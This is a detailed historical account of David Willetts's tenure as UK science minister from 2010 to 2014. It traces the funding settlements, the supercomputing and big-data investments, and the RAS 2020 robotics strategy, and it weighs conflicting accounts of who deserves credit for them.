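# David Willetts as UK science minister, 2010–14: public funding for computing, data science and robotics

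## What a science minister controlled, and the money Willetts secured

David Willetts was the United Kingdom's Minister for Universities and Science from May 2010 to July 2014, in David Cameron's Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition. In those years the government funded new supercomputers and research data services, and named robotics and "big data" (the analysis of very large datasets) among eight priority technologies. It also received its first national robotics strategy and announced the Alan Turing Institute, a £42 million national centre for data science. Over the same period it cut public spending sharply. How much of this was Willetts's doing depends on what a science minister could decide and how he secured the money.

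Willetts was a Conservative who had worked as a Treasury official and in Margaret Thatcher's policy unit, but he was not a scientist. At the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS), he ranked below Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrat Business Secretary, but also sat in Cabinet. In the Institute for Government's *David Willetts*, one of a series of interviews with former ministers, he explained that only BIS and the Treasury had Cabinet ministers from both parties. That gave him a legitimate way to deal with George Osborne, the Conservative Chancellor, without going through Cable. Cable seems not to have minded the division of labour. In the institute's *Vince Cable*, recorded in July 2015, he said he had been happy for the Conservative ministers to have "their own little empires", and that Willetts was only "a bit miffed" at not being secretary of state.

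### Which decisions belonged to ministers

By a convention called the Haldane principle, British ministers do not choose which research projects the state pays for. People had long disagreed about how far the principle reached, and Willetts (2010) tried to define its limits in a written statement to Parliament on 20 December. Ministers decide how much public money goes to science and how to split it between the research councils (the public bodies that award grants), the national academies and university research funding. They have no say over which projects or researchers win grants, or over how a council sets priorities within its allocation.

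Willetts left himself some discretion between those extremes. A minister could ask the councils what they might contribute to a national priority such as energy supply, provided this did not crowd out their other work, and had to approve the business case for any large new facility. Ministers used this discretion that same week when they divided the budget between the councils. They "took account" of how closely each council's plans matched a list of strategic priorities, as Jump (2010) reported in *'Learn to share more'* for the weekly Times Higher Education.

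Two years later Willetts claimed a wider role for government. In *Eight Great Technologies* (2013), a pamphlet for the think tank Policy Exchange, he wrote that the Haldane principle covered the resource budget, which pays for running costs and research grants, but that government had "a more direct role" in major capital spending. Capital pays for buildings, machines and equipment, including supercomputers and robotics laboratories. He also claimed a more direct role for government in choosing broad areas for the Technology Strategy Board, the public agency that funded business innovation. The 2010 statement had mentioned only large facilities and other long-term commitments of national significance.

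Ministers could also bring scientists and companies together. A few weeks into the job, Willetts went to the first meeting of the Space Leadership Council, which his Labour predecessor Paul Drayson had set up to do this. Officials offered him the chance to pause or review it, but he kept it and later copied it for other technologies. In the model described in the pamphlet, a BIS minister and a senior industrialist co-chair a council, which might commission a road map of where the technology, public research and business are heading over the next five years or so. Companies that can see the government's plans may then invest alongside them. Willetts thought this could change behaviour without new public money, although buying equipment such as a supercomputer still required funding.

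### The 2010 settlement

The coalition's first big fiscal act was a Spending Review that set every department's budget for four years. Vocational training, universities and science were the large items in BIS's budget. According to Willetts, the department and the Treasury had agreed by late June 2010 to cut science spending in cash terms, and Cable thought this was the best deal on offer. Willetts did not want to start as science minister with a cash cut, but he thought that fighting it inside BIS would make him look like a shop steward pleading before Cable.

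Willetts bypassed his department and lobbied Osborne and Ed Llewellyn, Cameron's chief of staff, without telling Cable. The Treasury promised only that if the sums left "any room in the roundings" on the last weekend of the negotiations, science would have it. On the Sunday evening Osborne rang to say that science would get cash protection. On the Monday BIS officials told Willetts he had misunderstood, because they had already agreed a cut of 10 or 15 per cent (he gives both figures). He told them to model flat cash instead. The Treasury then emailed its conditions, including that the assessment of research for its "impact" should go ahead, although Willetts had complained about such exercises in opposition. On Wednesday 20 October Osborne announced that the science budget would stay at £4.6 billion a year and would be ring-fenced so that it could not be spent on anything else.

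Willetts gave this account of his own success after leaving office, but reports from the time support much of it. *The appliance of science lobbying* (Jump, 2010), published eight days after the announcement, quoted a "well-placed source" who said that a 13 per cent real-terms cut was still likely until the final weekend. Ministers then found extra money by recalculating Treasury figures, which closely matches "room in the roundings". BBC News' *How science was saved from the axe* also described an "11th hour" rescue out of Treasury loose change, and The Independent's *Science* reported that many saw the result as a victory for Willetts. None of these reports mentions the phone call, so that detail rests on his account.

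They also credit more people than Willetts does. The BBC's sources named Cable alongside Willetts, as well as John Beddington, the government's chief scientist, and Adrian Smith, the senior BIS official for research, who had been making the economic case to Treasury officials. The Royal Society's *Comprehensive Spending Review 2010* records that on the day itself Willetts also gave credit to scientists, praising them on the radio for the evidence they had assembled. In the 2015 interview, Cable listed many of his own achievements but did not mention the science settlement.

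Some observers doubted that there had been a rescue. Willetts had told Times Higher Education that he and Cable had from the start regarded cutting the university teaching budget as the "least bad" option. Sceptics concluded that nobody had seriously planned deep cuts to research, and that the late reprieve was meant to produce a good headline. This is hard to rule out, since anonymous sources close to a negotiation usually have an interest in how it looks.

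The size of the last-weekend rescue is less certain than its timing. Flat cash meant a real-terms cut of about 9 per cent. If the alternative was Jump's 13 per cent real-terms cut, the rescue was worth about £200 million a year by the end of the period. If it was the 10 or 15 per cent cash cut that Willetts remembers, the rescue was worth between £460 million and £690 million a year.

### What the ring-fence left out

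The promised £4.6 billion covered only resource spending. The previous government's protected science budget had also included capital. The coalition took capital out and added the research grants that English universities received from their funding council, which kept the headline figure steady. The BBC reported that ministers did this so they could say they had frozen the science budget.

On the day of the settlement, Imran Khan, director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, called it an important "statement of intent" in *Government signals support for science and engineering* (2010), but pointed out that Germany and the United States were increasing their spending. A year later, the group calculated in *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering* (2011) that the science budget, on the old definition, would fall from £4.1 billion to £3.6 billion by 2014–15, a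 cut of 12 per cent before inflation. It also calculated that, across everything covered by either definition, the research system would get nearly £1.7 billion less over the period than if spending had stayed at the level planned for 2010–11.

Inflation would further reduce the value of the flat cash budget. The Treasury expected a loss of just under 10 per cent over four years, according to BBC News' *Q&A*. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, using consumer price inflation, then above 4 per cent a year, put the loss at 14 per cent by 2015. It warned that the loss could reach 20 per cent if laboratory costs rose faster than other prices.

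The deepest cuts were to capital spending. Willetts told a Commons committee in November 2010 to expect a cut of 44 per cent, as Jump (2010) reported in *Capital pains*. The December allocations were slightly worse, with Jump giving an average fall of 45.7 per cent against 2010–11. The cuts ranged from 14.6 per cent for the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which runs big shared machines, to 77 per cent for the Medical Research Council. The capital lines in the campaign's own table show the same proportional fall, from £872 million in 2010–11 to an average of about £474 million a year, excluding a £100 million top-up in the March 2011 Budget. Over four years, that is £1.6 billion less than if capital had stayed at its 2010–11 level.

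Paul Nurse, the president of the Royal Society, said that cutting capital spending made no sense as a long-term strategy and that the government should reverse the cut as soon as it could afford to. Willetts replied that universities would have to "learn to share and pool more".

The money then came back in stages, and Willetts's access to Osborne helped a great deal. Once or twice a year BIS sent the Chancellor a formal letter of requests, which by Willetts's account the Treasury usually ignored. Willetts instead asked Osborne's advisers what the next Budget was meant to achieve, then brought them items from the BIS list rewritten to fit. When the Treasury wanted more business investment, he offered a fund for university research buildings in which £100 million of public money would go only to universities that raised twice as much from companies. He also kept Osborne happy by reporting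 progress and offering him openings. Six months after Osborne had paid for some business incubators on campuses, Willetts would tell him that the walls were going up and ask whether he would like to open one.

By January 2013 Willetts could point to £1.5 billion of extra capital funding for science since the Spending Review, nearly enough to cover the shortfall. In Times Higher Education's *Outside the ring-fence, beyond Haldane* (2013), he said that spending was "roughly" back to its level over the previous decade, and that Labour had inflated the earlier figures by bringing projects forward before the election.

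Over the whole period, Willetts won back most of the capital funding that his own government had cut from science, but ministers gained more control over how it was spent. The 2010 cut had fallen on budgets that the research councils and the universities' funding council would have distributed, whereas ministers earmarked much of the replacement money for particular areas. When Times Higher Education put this to him, Willetts said that these were areas "where governments do legitimately decide", provided they took the best advice. The Chancellor may well have been more willing to pay for graphene or supercomputers, which he could announce, than to restore the councils' general equipment budgets. Computing and robotics did well from this arrangement because ministers wanted to fund both.

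### From 53 candidates to eight

The largest sum was £600 million in the Autumn Statement of December 2012, and Willetts spent most of a summer on the list of eight technologies that went with it. In *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on* (2023), Willetts says he started from a report by the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. He thought it excellent, except that it offered 53 technologies, some very narrow. The Technology Strategy Board and the research councils had their own ideas. Willetts wanted a short list that a layman could understand, in time for the Autumn Statement, so he involved Osborne early. By his account, he drafted the speech that Osborne gave at the Royal Society in November 2012. Osborne presented the eight technologies there and invited criticism. He received little, which Willetts attributed to the amount of consultation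 beforehand. The prospect of funding may also have discouraged objections.

A technology had to be an important area of scientific advance, Britain had to have a distinctive capability in it, and it had to be developed enough for someone to identify commercial opportunities. In big data, Britain's strengths were mathematics and unusually long, complete datasets, such as health records and weather observations. Because British factories used few robots, the case for robotics rested on software for machines that act without constant human control. Willetts applied the criteria with some flexibility, including agricultural science even though he admitted in the pamphlet that it was "not strictly a general purpose technology like the others".

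On 24 January 2013 Willetts told Parliament how he would divide the money, most of it capital. The table shows the full breakdown from Hansard, the official record, and adds each item's share.

| Item | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Big data and energy-efficient computing | 189 | 31.5% |
| Research campuses | 65 | 10.8% |
| Synthetic biology | 50 | 8.3% |
| Research equipment and infrastructure | 50 | 8.3% |
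| Advanced materials | 45 | 7.5% |
| Centre for manufacturing biological medicines | 38 | 6.3% |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 35 | 5.8% |
| Energy storage | 30 | 5.0% |
| National Composites Centre | 28 | 4.7% |
| Measurement laboratory | 25 | 4.2% |
| Space technology programme | 25 | 4.2% |
| Regenerative medicine | 20 | 3.3% |
| **Total** | **600** | **100%** |

Big data received nearly a third of the money, more than five times as much as robotics, which received £35 million for centres of excellence in and around universities. Willetts grouped some of the smaller sums differently in a speech the same day, for instance counting part of the campus money as agricultural science, but he gave the same figures for big data and robotics.

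Willetts gave two different accounts of whose list it was. In that speech, *Eight great technologies*, he said "It is not my personal view" and described the list as distilled from the work of experts, whose reports the government had published. Ten years later, in *Identifying the technologies that will be key to the UK's future*, he called it "my own contribution as Science Minister". He had good reason to emphasise the experts in 2013, when he was answering the charge that politicians fall for glitzy projects, while in 2023 he was looking back on what he had done. The two accounts are compatible if the experts supplied the candidates and Willetts made the selection. Most of the choosing was in cutting the list from 53 to eight, which by his own account he did himself, with advice.

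His later account also changes the first item on the list. In both of his 2023 retellings, Willetts summarised the thinking of a decade earlier as a plan to invest in "AI and big data". The 2013 pamphlet never uses the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", though it does describe algorithms that find unrecognised patterns in massive datasets, and robots that learn and take decisions. His stated case was for data, the computers to process it and clever software that would save energy, which together covered much of what AI would need. In 2023 he conceded that he had probably been too optimistic about the software, and that computing power and the volume of data had mattered more.

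### What the research council decided for itself

In the same speech Willetts announced £350 million for centres for doctoral training, which teach PhD students in groups around a shared subject. This was more than half the size of the £600 million package and ten times the robotics money. According to Hansard, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which covers computing and robotics, was paying for the centres from its existing budget, so the money was not Willetts's to allocate. The funding would renew a set of centres dating from 2008, before the coalition took office. The subjects Willetts listed ranged from nuclear energy to regenerative medicine, and the closest to AI were "data to knowledge" and the digital economy.

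EPSRC found that money in a resource budget that was due to fall by 3 per cent in cash terms over the four years, from about £771 million in 2010–11, according to The Engineer's *Science minister announces funding plans*. Grants for research in artificial intelligence and machine learning came from the same budget. Willetts had helped to protect the total science budget and had a say in EPSRC's share of it. Under the rules he had set out in December 2010, the council chose which projects and people to fund.

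## Supercomputers and research data

Research computing was one of the first areas to benefit when capital funding began to return after the 2010 cut. The March 2011 Budget included £7.5 million for supercomputing at Daresbury, a public science campus in Cheshire. On 13 July Willetts brought together academics, manufacturers, computer suppliers and research council experts to discuss "e-infrastructure", the government's term for the supercomputers, data storage, networks and software used in research. He then asked Dominic Tildesley, a professor and a research executive at the consumer goods company Unilever, to write a national plan.

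On 3 October, BIS (2011) announced the capital funding in *£145 million investment in e-infrastructure*, drawing on Tildesley's unfinished work. The money was on top of the ring-fenced science budget and depended on a business case that the research councils were still writing. The Autumn Statement on 29 November added £13 million, which the Science Media Centre, a press office for science, listed as funding for the second phase of a new national supercomputer, ARCHER. The government did not publish Tildesley's plan until January 2012.

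Tildesley had about two months for most of the work. He managed it because two earlier reports, one by academics and the other by the research and funding councils, had already set out much of the case. Willetts's contribution was to turn that case into a request that the Treasury would fund.

### Tildesley's plan

In *A Strategic Vision for UK e-Infrastructure*, Tildesley described Britain as falling behind. The world's fastest supercomputer, in Japan, was about thirty times as powerful as HECToR, Britain's national machine. The number of British machines among the world's 500 fastest had halved in four years, while France and Germany had improved. The government was already spending about £200 million a year on computing and data for academics, but the research councils each made their own arrangements and nobody planned for the whole country.

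Tildesley's proposals centred on software, which he wanted to have equal standing with hardware. A major program might stay in use for ten or twenty years, while the hardware lasted two or three, and much of the older code needed rewriting for machines with 100,000 processor cores. He wanted a few specialist centres to write and maintain the software. Companies would rent computing time and expertise, and he hoped they would cover about 30 per cent of the cost by 2020.

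His evidence for the economic return was thin. The plan's summary promised £10 of added value to the economy within two years for every £1 of public money spent on industrial use, and £25 after five years. Both figures were projections from three pilot projects with Scottish companies, which had cost £256,000 in total.

Tildesley also recommended a leadership council like the one Willetts had kept for space. It would meet four times a year and advise on both equipment and running costs, and the minister would make the final decision. The government set up the E-infrastructure Leadership Council in March 2012. BIS was still giving it new subjects to investigate in 2015, after Willetts had left the post.

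### What the £158 million bought

On 1 December 2011, *£158 million investment in e-infrastructure to power growth and innovation* (BIS, 2011) set out how the department would divide the enlarged sum.

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| ARCHER national supercomputer | 43 |
| Research networks, including the universities' Janet network | 31 |
| Daresbury campus | 30 |
| Data storage for the research councils | 24 |
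| Specialist supercomputers | 19 |
| Fund for shared university projects | 6.5 |
| Satellite data | 4.75 |
| **Total** | **158.25** |

ARCHER was the largest item. It could do about 1.56 million billion calculations a second on numbers with decimal points, or 1.56 petaflops, according to the University of Edinburgh's *New £43m, 1.56 Petaflops supercomputing service for UK research*. The leading machines elsewhere had reached one petaflop in 2008, so Britain was catching up rather than taking the lead. The American company Cray built the hardware, the university housed it, and staff from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre and the Daresbury Laboratory looked after it.

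ARCHER replaced HECToR, which had been running since 2007. National supercomputers become outdated quickly, so any government would have had to decide on a successor. But after the 2010 capital cut, the councils would have struggled to pay for one without the extra money.

The Daresbury money went largely to the Hartree Centre, which the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) set up to develop software and help companies use supercomputers. This was the part of the package closest to Tildesley's plan. Together with the £7.5 million from the Budget, the £30 million roughly matches the "initial £37million" that the government later said it had put into Hartree. Unilever was among the first companies to work at Daresbury. In September 2015 BIS and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), defending their own investment, told a parliamentary committee that Unilever had cut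 stability testing for fabric softeners from 12 weeks to 45 minutes (*Joint written evidence submitted by the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills*).

Some of the specialist money upgraded DiRAC, a network of computers for particle physics and astronomy that STFC had established in 2009. The Government Office for Science's inventory, *Science Landscape Seminar Series*, lists five DiRAC systems, two in Cambridge and one each in Durham, Edinburgh and Leicester, with designs suited to different physics problems. Climate researchers got £1 million towards a machine they shared with the Met Office, and a genome centre in Norwich got new computers. The e-Infrastructure Leadership Council's *Resources available to UK industry and the public sector* (2012) also lists regional centres in northern and southern England, the Midlands and the west of Scotland among the results of the 2011 investment.

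All this was capital spending. Tildesley had warned that running costs mattered at least as much, and in the existing programme they were considerably higher than the capital costs. When BIS announced the £145 million, it left the extra running costs to be worked out in the business case. Each new machine would need electricity and specialist staff while the science resource budget was frozen in cash terms.

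### Where the £189 million went

The next large sum, £189 million for big data and energy-efficient computing, came from the £600 million package of December 2012. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science, coordinated the programme, according to *ICT*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Vaizey, 2014). Announcements between February 2013 and February 2014 account for about £153 million of the £189 million.

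| Recipient and purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| ESRC: research using government records | 34 |
| ESRC: business and local government data | 14 |
| ESRC: rest of its £64 million programme | 16 |
| Medical Research Council: computing for biology and medicine | 50 |
| Hartree Centre and partners: energy-efficient computing | 19 |
| Hartree Centre and partners: computing for a giant radio telescope | 11 |
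| Natural Environment Research Council: environmental data | 4.6 |
| Arts and Humanities Research Council: open data | 4 |
| Remainder | 36.4 |
| **Total** | **189** |

Some of these items are more clearly linked to the £189 million than others. ESRC's *The Big Data Family is born* places its programme, including the £34 million for government records, within the Chancellor's 2012 funding for the eight technologies. Osborne announced the two Hartree grants on a visit to Daresbury, and *Chancellor announces boost for state of the art computing* (2013) attributes them to the £600 million package, in which the £189 million is the line they fit best. The medical, environmental and arts projects come from *£73 million to improve access to data and drive innovation* (2014), which mentions the £189 million but does not quite say that it paid for them. DCC's *Report from the RCUK/POST Big Data exhibition*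 covers a display of research council projects in Parliament in July 2014 and describes the projects on show as recipients of the £189 million.

Willetts presented the whole £73 million as new funding, but WiredGov's *David Willetts MP to announce £14 million funding boost* shows that at least £14 million of it came from the £64 million ESRC had announced the previous October.

Most of the identifiable money went to social science and medicine. Energy-efficient computing, which was named in the programme's title, received £19 million, a tenth of the total. EPSRC, the research council that funds computing, received none of the identified sums, although it may have received part of the remainder.

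### Getting access to government records

The £34 million paid to set up the Administrative Data Research Network. Administrative data are records that public bodies collect in the course of their work rather than for research. Linking records from different departments can show, for instance, how people's schooling relates to their later earnings, but it also makes individuals easier to identify.

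The network had a research centre in each of the four nations, led by the universities of Southampton, Edinburgh and Swansea and Queen's University Belfast, and a central data service at Essex. BIS's *Seizing the data opportunity* (2013), the government's data strategy, describes the main safeguards. Researchers would take part in a national training and accreditation scheme. The centres would provide linked records in ways that prevented the identification of individuals, and researchers would analyse them in secure facilities called "safe settings". A single governance structure would oversee the centres and keep decisions consistent across them.

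Funding did not settle whether departments could legally share their records. ESRC, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, had formed the taskforce that designed the centres in December 2011, under Alan Langlands. It recommended a new law to give researchers access to the records and make linking them more efficient. The government accepted the case for the centres but promised only to "explore options" for legislation, while the Law Commission reviewed the existing rules. Ten years later Willetts wrote that administrative data had proved as valuable as he expected, but that harnessing them "remains a work in progress".

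Willetts was blunter about health data. He wrote that Britain still described National Health Service records as a uniquely valuable dataset, but that accessing and using them was "proving very hard". The coding could also be misleading. The records showed when a woman became pregnant but had no entry for giving birth, so during the Covid pandemic some women remained pregnant indefinitely in the data, and advice against vaccinating them could remain in force. His main example of success was UK Biobank, a health research database that dates from 2006, four years before he took office.

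Willetts's big data plans also included £23.5 million for the Life Study, a birth cohort study, which follows a group of children from birth. HPC-SIG, a group of university supercomputing centres, described it as Britain's largest national birth cohort so far, with a target of 100,000 babies. Willetts blamed the study's collapse partly on medical researchers and social scientists having different conventions, for example on the confidentiality of personal data. This disagreement was fundamental because the study's purpose was to combine medical and social data.

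### How much of this was for artificial intelligence

Scientists wanted the supercomputers mainly for simulation, which means calculating from known physical laws how a system will behave. The leadership council expected researchers to use ARCHER for climate modelling, engineering, materials science and chemistry. Tildesley's examples included the flow of air over an aircraft and the effect of a car crash on a passenger's internal organs. Machine learning, by contrast, finds patterns in data without starting from physical laws.

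Tildesley expected the two kinds of computing to converge, and one of his examples was very close to machine learning. Unilever wanted a chemical for antiperspirants that would block a particular protein. Its scientists took known active compounds from a database of 5.5 million measurements and built a model that related a compound's structure to its effect. They used the model to identify 166 candidates among 13.8 million compounds that suppliers could provide. In laboratory tests, 24 worked at very low concentrations, and the best was 112 times as potent as the company's previous lead compound. The project took four months.

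The hardware was mostly unsuited to modern machine learning, which runs largely on graphics processors, chips that perform the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. GO-Science identified one machine in the southern English consortium, Emerald, as a graphics-processor system. It listed ARCHER as a Cray XC30 and described Hartree's main machines, both IBM designs, but mentioned no graphics processors at either site, which suggests that the larger purchases relied on conventional chips. Tildesley had foreseen that future supercomputers would use accelerators, a class of chip that includes graphics processors, but he treated them chiefly as a problem for programmers.

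BIS and DCMS put the usual life of computing and data hardware at three to five years, so equipment from the 2011 programme was due for replacement by about 2018. Any lasting benefit to artificial intelligence had to come through the datasets, the people who learned to run large systems, and the institutions that employed them. Willetts had bet on efficient software, but later conceded that it was no substitute for computing power.

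### IBM and the question of credit

The Hartree Centre eventually received money explicitly for AI. Willetts wrote in 2023 that he "was involved in persuading IBM" to locate some of its cognitive computing research there, by committing public money to the programme. Cognitive computing was IBM's name for systems such as Watson, which answers questions asked in ordinary language.

The dates support only part of his claim. IBM's chief executive in Britain welcomed the £145 million in October 2011, and the company was working at Daresbury by February 2013. Hartree was a joint venture between IBM and STFC, and the 2011 money paid for its first machines. All of this happened while Willetts was minister, but he left in July 2014. The government announced £113 million for cognitive computing at Hartree on 3 December, when Greg Clark was science minister, as WiredGov's *Boosting UK competitiveness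 using cognitive computing and big data* (2014) records. IBM's part of the deal followed in June 2015 under a third minister, Jo Johnson. WiredGov's *£313 Million Boost For UK Big Data Research* (2015) reports that the company offered technology and expertise worth up to £200 million, including access to Watson and at least 24 researchers.

Willetts may well have started the negotiations with IBM, since talks on this scale take time. He does not say in his account when he spoke to IBM or which public money he had in mind. He can fairly claim credit for the early investment that gave IBM a reason to be at Daresbury, but his successors and Osborne, who was Chancellor throughout, decided to spend £113 million on cognitive computing.

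By September 2015 BIS had counted £520.7 million of capital funding for computing and data since 2011. Ministers announced £407 million of this while Willetts was minister, including £42 million for the Alan Turing Institute. Osborne provided the money, and Willetts called the 2011 meeting, commissioned the plan and made big data a priority. Tildesley wrote the plan, drawing on work by academics and the research councils. The councils developed the business case for the 2011 money and ran most of the machines with the universities. ESRC, the Medical Research Council and Wellcome had started work on access to government records a year before Willetts had the £189 million to spend.

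## The robotics programme and the RAS 2020 strategy

Robotics was harder to organise than computing. In his January 2013 speech on the eight technologies, Willetts said that research on robots was fragmented because they had uses in so many industries, and that no single large company led their development. British factories were also slow to buy them. Willetts wrote in the accompanying pamphlet that, outside car-making, Britain had 25 robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 235 in Japan and 127 in Germany. He thought this might be one reason industrial productivity lagged.

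Most of the new money went to research, and better-organised research would not by itself put more robots into factories. In April 2014 the MP Simon Kirby asked what BIS spent on commercial robotics. Willetts's reply, in *2014 Parliamentary Question to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills*, included one scheme aimed directly at factories. Advisers had visited small and medium-sized manufacturers to look for work that robots could do, and had carried out 268 one-day reviews. The scheme cost £600,000 over two years and ended in September 2013.

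Willetts favoured this balance because he thought other countries were already established in the obvious areas: Germany in manufacturing, Japan in humanoid robots to look after the elderly, and the United States in cars and aircraft. That left software, on which he had based his case for robotics. His best example of British skill in this field was a driverless car from Oxford's Mobile Robotics Group that did not depend on satellite positioning or Google's maps.

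### The 2012 meeting and the £35 million

The state was already funding robotics before Willetts put it on his list. In May 2012 he spoke at the opening of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and announced money for 22 university projects, which EPSRC led with eight partners, including BAE Systems and the nuclear site operator Sellafield Ltd. The University of Bristol's *£16 million boost for UK robotics* records that industry contributed over £4 million in support. The Technology Strategy Board had also backed ASTRAEA, a £62 million programme to develop pilotless civil aircraft, since about 2007, under Labour.

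In October 2012 Willetts convened a meeting of robotics experts at the Royal Academy of Engineering. The discussion showed a need for better coordination, and the participants proposed academic centres of excellence that would do basic research and turn it into products. The Technology Strategy Board then created the robotics and autonomous systems special interest group (RAS SIG), made up of researchers, companies and officials, to write a road map. The group traced its origin to Willetts's meeting. It held its first workshop on 23 January 2013. The next day Willetts announced £35 million for the centres, and the Technology Strategy Board promised up to £1 million for feasibility studies.

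Willetts said the centres would provide training, equipment and business contacts, and would be "the missing link" between small companies and large ones. EPSRC's part of the money was only for capital spending. Process Engineering's *Cash injection for technology development* (2013) reported that in April 2013 EPSRC invited universities to bid for £25 million. Willetts announced the results in July. According to Times Higher Education's *Willetts announces funding for 'great technologies'* (2013), universities added £8.4 million and companies £6 million. One award paid for micro-engineering facilities at Imperial College London for making miniature surgical robots.

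EPSRC ran the same competition for advanced materials and energy storage, which allows a rough comparison. Companies put in 24p for every pound of public money in robotics, against 18p in materials and 19p in storage. So industry was interested, although £6 million spread over several universities was not a large investment.

The other £10 million was probably the investment in marine autonomous systems, made through the Natural Environment Research Council, that Willetts counted in his answer to Kirby. It would bring the total to exactly £35 million. Unmanned Systems Technology (2015), a trade magazine, traces the Marine Robotics Innovation Centre in Southampton to the eight technologies funding. Willetts was backing a field in which Britain was already strong. Vehicles from the National Oceanography Centre had explored beneath melting polar ice shelves and found the world's deepest known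 hydrothermal vent before this funding was available.

EPSRC also funded four centres for doctoral training in robotics, in Edinburgh, Bristol, Oxford and Loughborough, as part of the wider round paid for from its existing budget. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) gives their cost as £19 million, while the government had earlier said £20 million. The research councils told the committee that EPSRC's robotics funding had tripled since 2010, to £33.8 million. The priority ministers gave robotics may have encouraged EPSRC, but it had begun to build up the field before the list existed, as the 2012 projects show.

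### What RAS 2020 proposed

The special interest group published its strategy, *RAS 2020*, in July 2014. The National Oceanography Centre's *NOC welcomes new UK Strategy* describes it as the result of nearly two years' work. David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, and Rob Buckingham, who had led a company that made snake-like robot arms for confined and hazardous spaces, helped write it. Willetts attended the launch in the month he left office. City A.M.'s *UK ramps up robot research with new funding* reported him as saying that robots were "very much of the here and now".

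The group defined robotics and autonomous systems broadly, as tools that could perceive their surroundings, reason about events, make or revise plans and control their own actions. Most robots in use could do little of this. A factory robot is usually automated, meaning it repeats a fixed sequence in a predictable place. The group reserved "autonomous" for systems that choose between courses of action based on their goals and what happens around them, even in an unfamiliar setting. An autonomous car, for instance, has to react to weather and traffic. The Commons committee thought such autonomy came close to artificial intelligence, and that "robotics and AI", the more common label in the digital sector, covered essentially the same technology.

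The strategy had five strands: coordination, assets, challenges, clusters and skills. "Assets" were real sites for testing robots, and "challenges" were competitions held there. The trade magazine Drives & Controls explained that a robot that works in a laboratory may fail in a mine or a reactor, and that a competition on a real site would expose the weakness early. It added that if the same site and task served several industries, companies would also see how others had solved similar problems, and a small firm would have a larger first market. Clusters were local groups of laboratories and companies, and the skills strand covered training people to work in them.

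According to Drives & Controls, the group advised Britain to leave general-purpose industrial robots alone and aim to lead in niches such as decommissioning nuclear plants, autonomous undersea vehicles, and tiny drones that carry sensors over farmland. The case for nuclear robots was easy to make because people cannot safely do much of the work, the state owns most of the sites, and decommissioning is very expensive. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ISCF Robotics Brochure 2020* (2020) put the total British cost at £60 billion, mostly at Sellafield, and cited a National Nuclear Laboratory estimate that robotics would account for 20 per cent of spending on complex decommissioning.

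The size of the whole market was much less certain. The group cited an estimate by the consultants McKinsey that these technologies would have an impact on global markets of between $1.9 trillion and $6.4 trillion a year by 2025. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, so the estimate was of little help in deciding how much to invest.

On safety and regulation, the group thought government could be particularly useful in writing suitable laws and standards. It wanted more detailed discussions with the British Standards Institution and the Civil Aviation Authority. It also wanted to build public trust, partly through persuasion, to "continue changing public perceptions", and partly by finding out what worried people.

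Greg Clark, who succeeded Willetts as science minister, replied to all eight recommendations in March 2015. The table summarises the answers in his *Response to the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy*.

| Recommendation | Clark's answer |
|---|---|
| Invest more in the five strands | Listed current spending and announced a £5 million EPSRC grant to Oxford's Mobile Robotics Group |
| Make funding agencies work together formally, from research to product | Left the agencies free to arrange this themselves |
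| Set up a leadership council | Agreed, and told officials to do it |
| Work more with the EU, investors and companies | Pointed to up to €700 million of EU robotics money for 2015–2020 |
| Consult on test sites and cross-industry challenges | Cited a £19 million driverless car competition and left the rest to the robotics community |
| Talk to regulators and standards bodies | Cited work already under way on cars, aircraft and care robots |
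| Engage the public | Supported it, and asked the group to carry on |
| Promote Britain to foreign investors | Said the trade department was already doing so |

Most of this described things that were already happening. The driverless car competition provided actual funding and fitted the group's idea of a challenge well, since it put test vehicles on the roads of four towns and cities. But the leadership council was the only new body Clark promised.

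### Whose strategy it was

Accounts differ on how far the government backed *RAS 2020*. The NDA Research Board, which advises the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, wrote that the government had "sponsored" it. In April 2014 Willetts told Kirby that BIS had "worked with" the group to develop a national strategy. Buckingham told the Commons committee that the government had neither paid for the strategy nor requested it, and that it still needed formal adoption. Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the new name for the Technology Strategy Board, confirmed that it was "not an official Government strategy".

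*RAS 2020* was a proposal by experts whom the government had brought together, and ministers were free to accept or reject it. Buckingham was right about its status, but Willetts had more to do with it than "not requested" implies. He called the meeting that led to the group, and he said publicly in January 2013 that it would produce an outline road map. The Technology Strategy Board hosted the work. In The Engineer's *The robot innovation challenge*, the agency described founding the group and developing the strategy in consultation with EPSRC and the robotics industry.

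The membership of the group shaped its advice. ABB Robotics, which sells industrial robots, complained to the committee that academic interests had driven the strategy, that the group had heard little from manufacturers, and that it had had "very little impact on productivity". ABB had a commercial interest in a strategy that sold more factory robots, but its complaint concerned the gap that Willetts had begun with. The group's decision that Britain should not try to lead in factory robots was reasonable as a view about what to develop and sell, but it did nothing for the manufacturers who were failing to buy them.

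### The council that never met

Leadership councils were the standard tool of Willetts's industrial policy. He co-chaired councils for space, e-infrastructure and synthetic biology, but did not set one up for robotics in the 21 months between the October 2012 meeting and his departure. This may be because robotics had no dominant company, and the model needed a senior industrialist as co-chair.

The government published Clark's reply on 23 March 2015 and repeated his promise of a council in a press release, *Government wants UK to lead global robotics technology*. Just over six weeks later, the Conservatives won the general election outright and the coalition ended. Sajid Javid replaced Cable as Business Secretary, and Clark moved to another department. Buckingham told the Commons committee in 2016 that the council "did not happen" because "there was a change of Government and a slight change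 of direction".

In his 2023 retelling, Willetts was blunter about such changes, complaining of ambitious schemes "binned by new ministers" who were proud to be rid of them. He attributed much of the churn to brief periods when people sceptical of any industrial strategy prevailed, after which others slowly rebuilt what had gone. His complaint was general, and he had an obvious interest in making it, but it fits what happened to the robotics council. Clark's promise also came late, with officials asked to arrange the council only a few weeks before an election. A council that already existed, with a minister as chair and companies taking part, would have been harder to drop.

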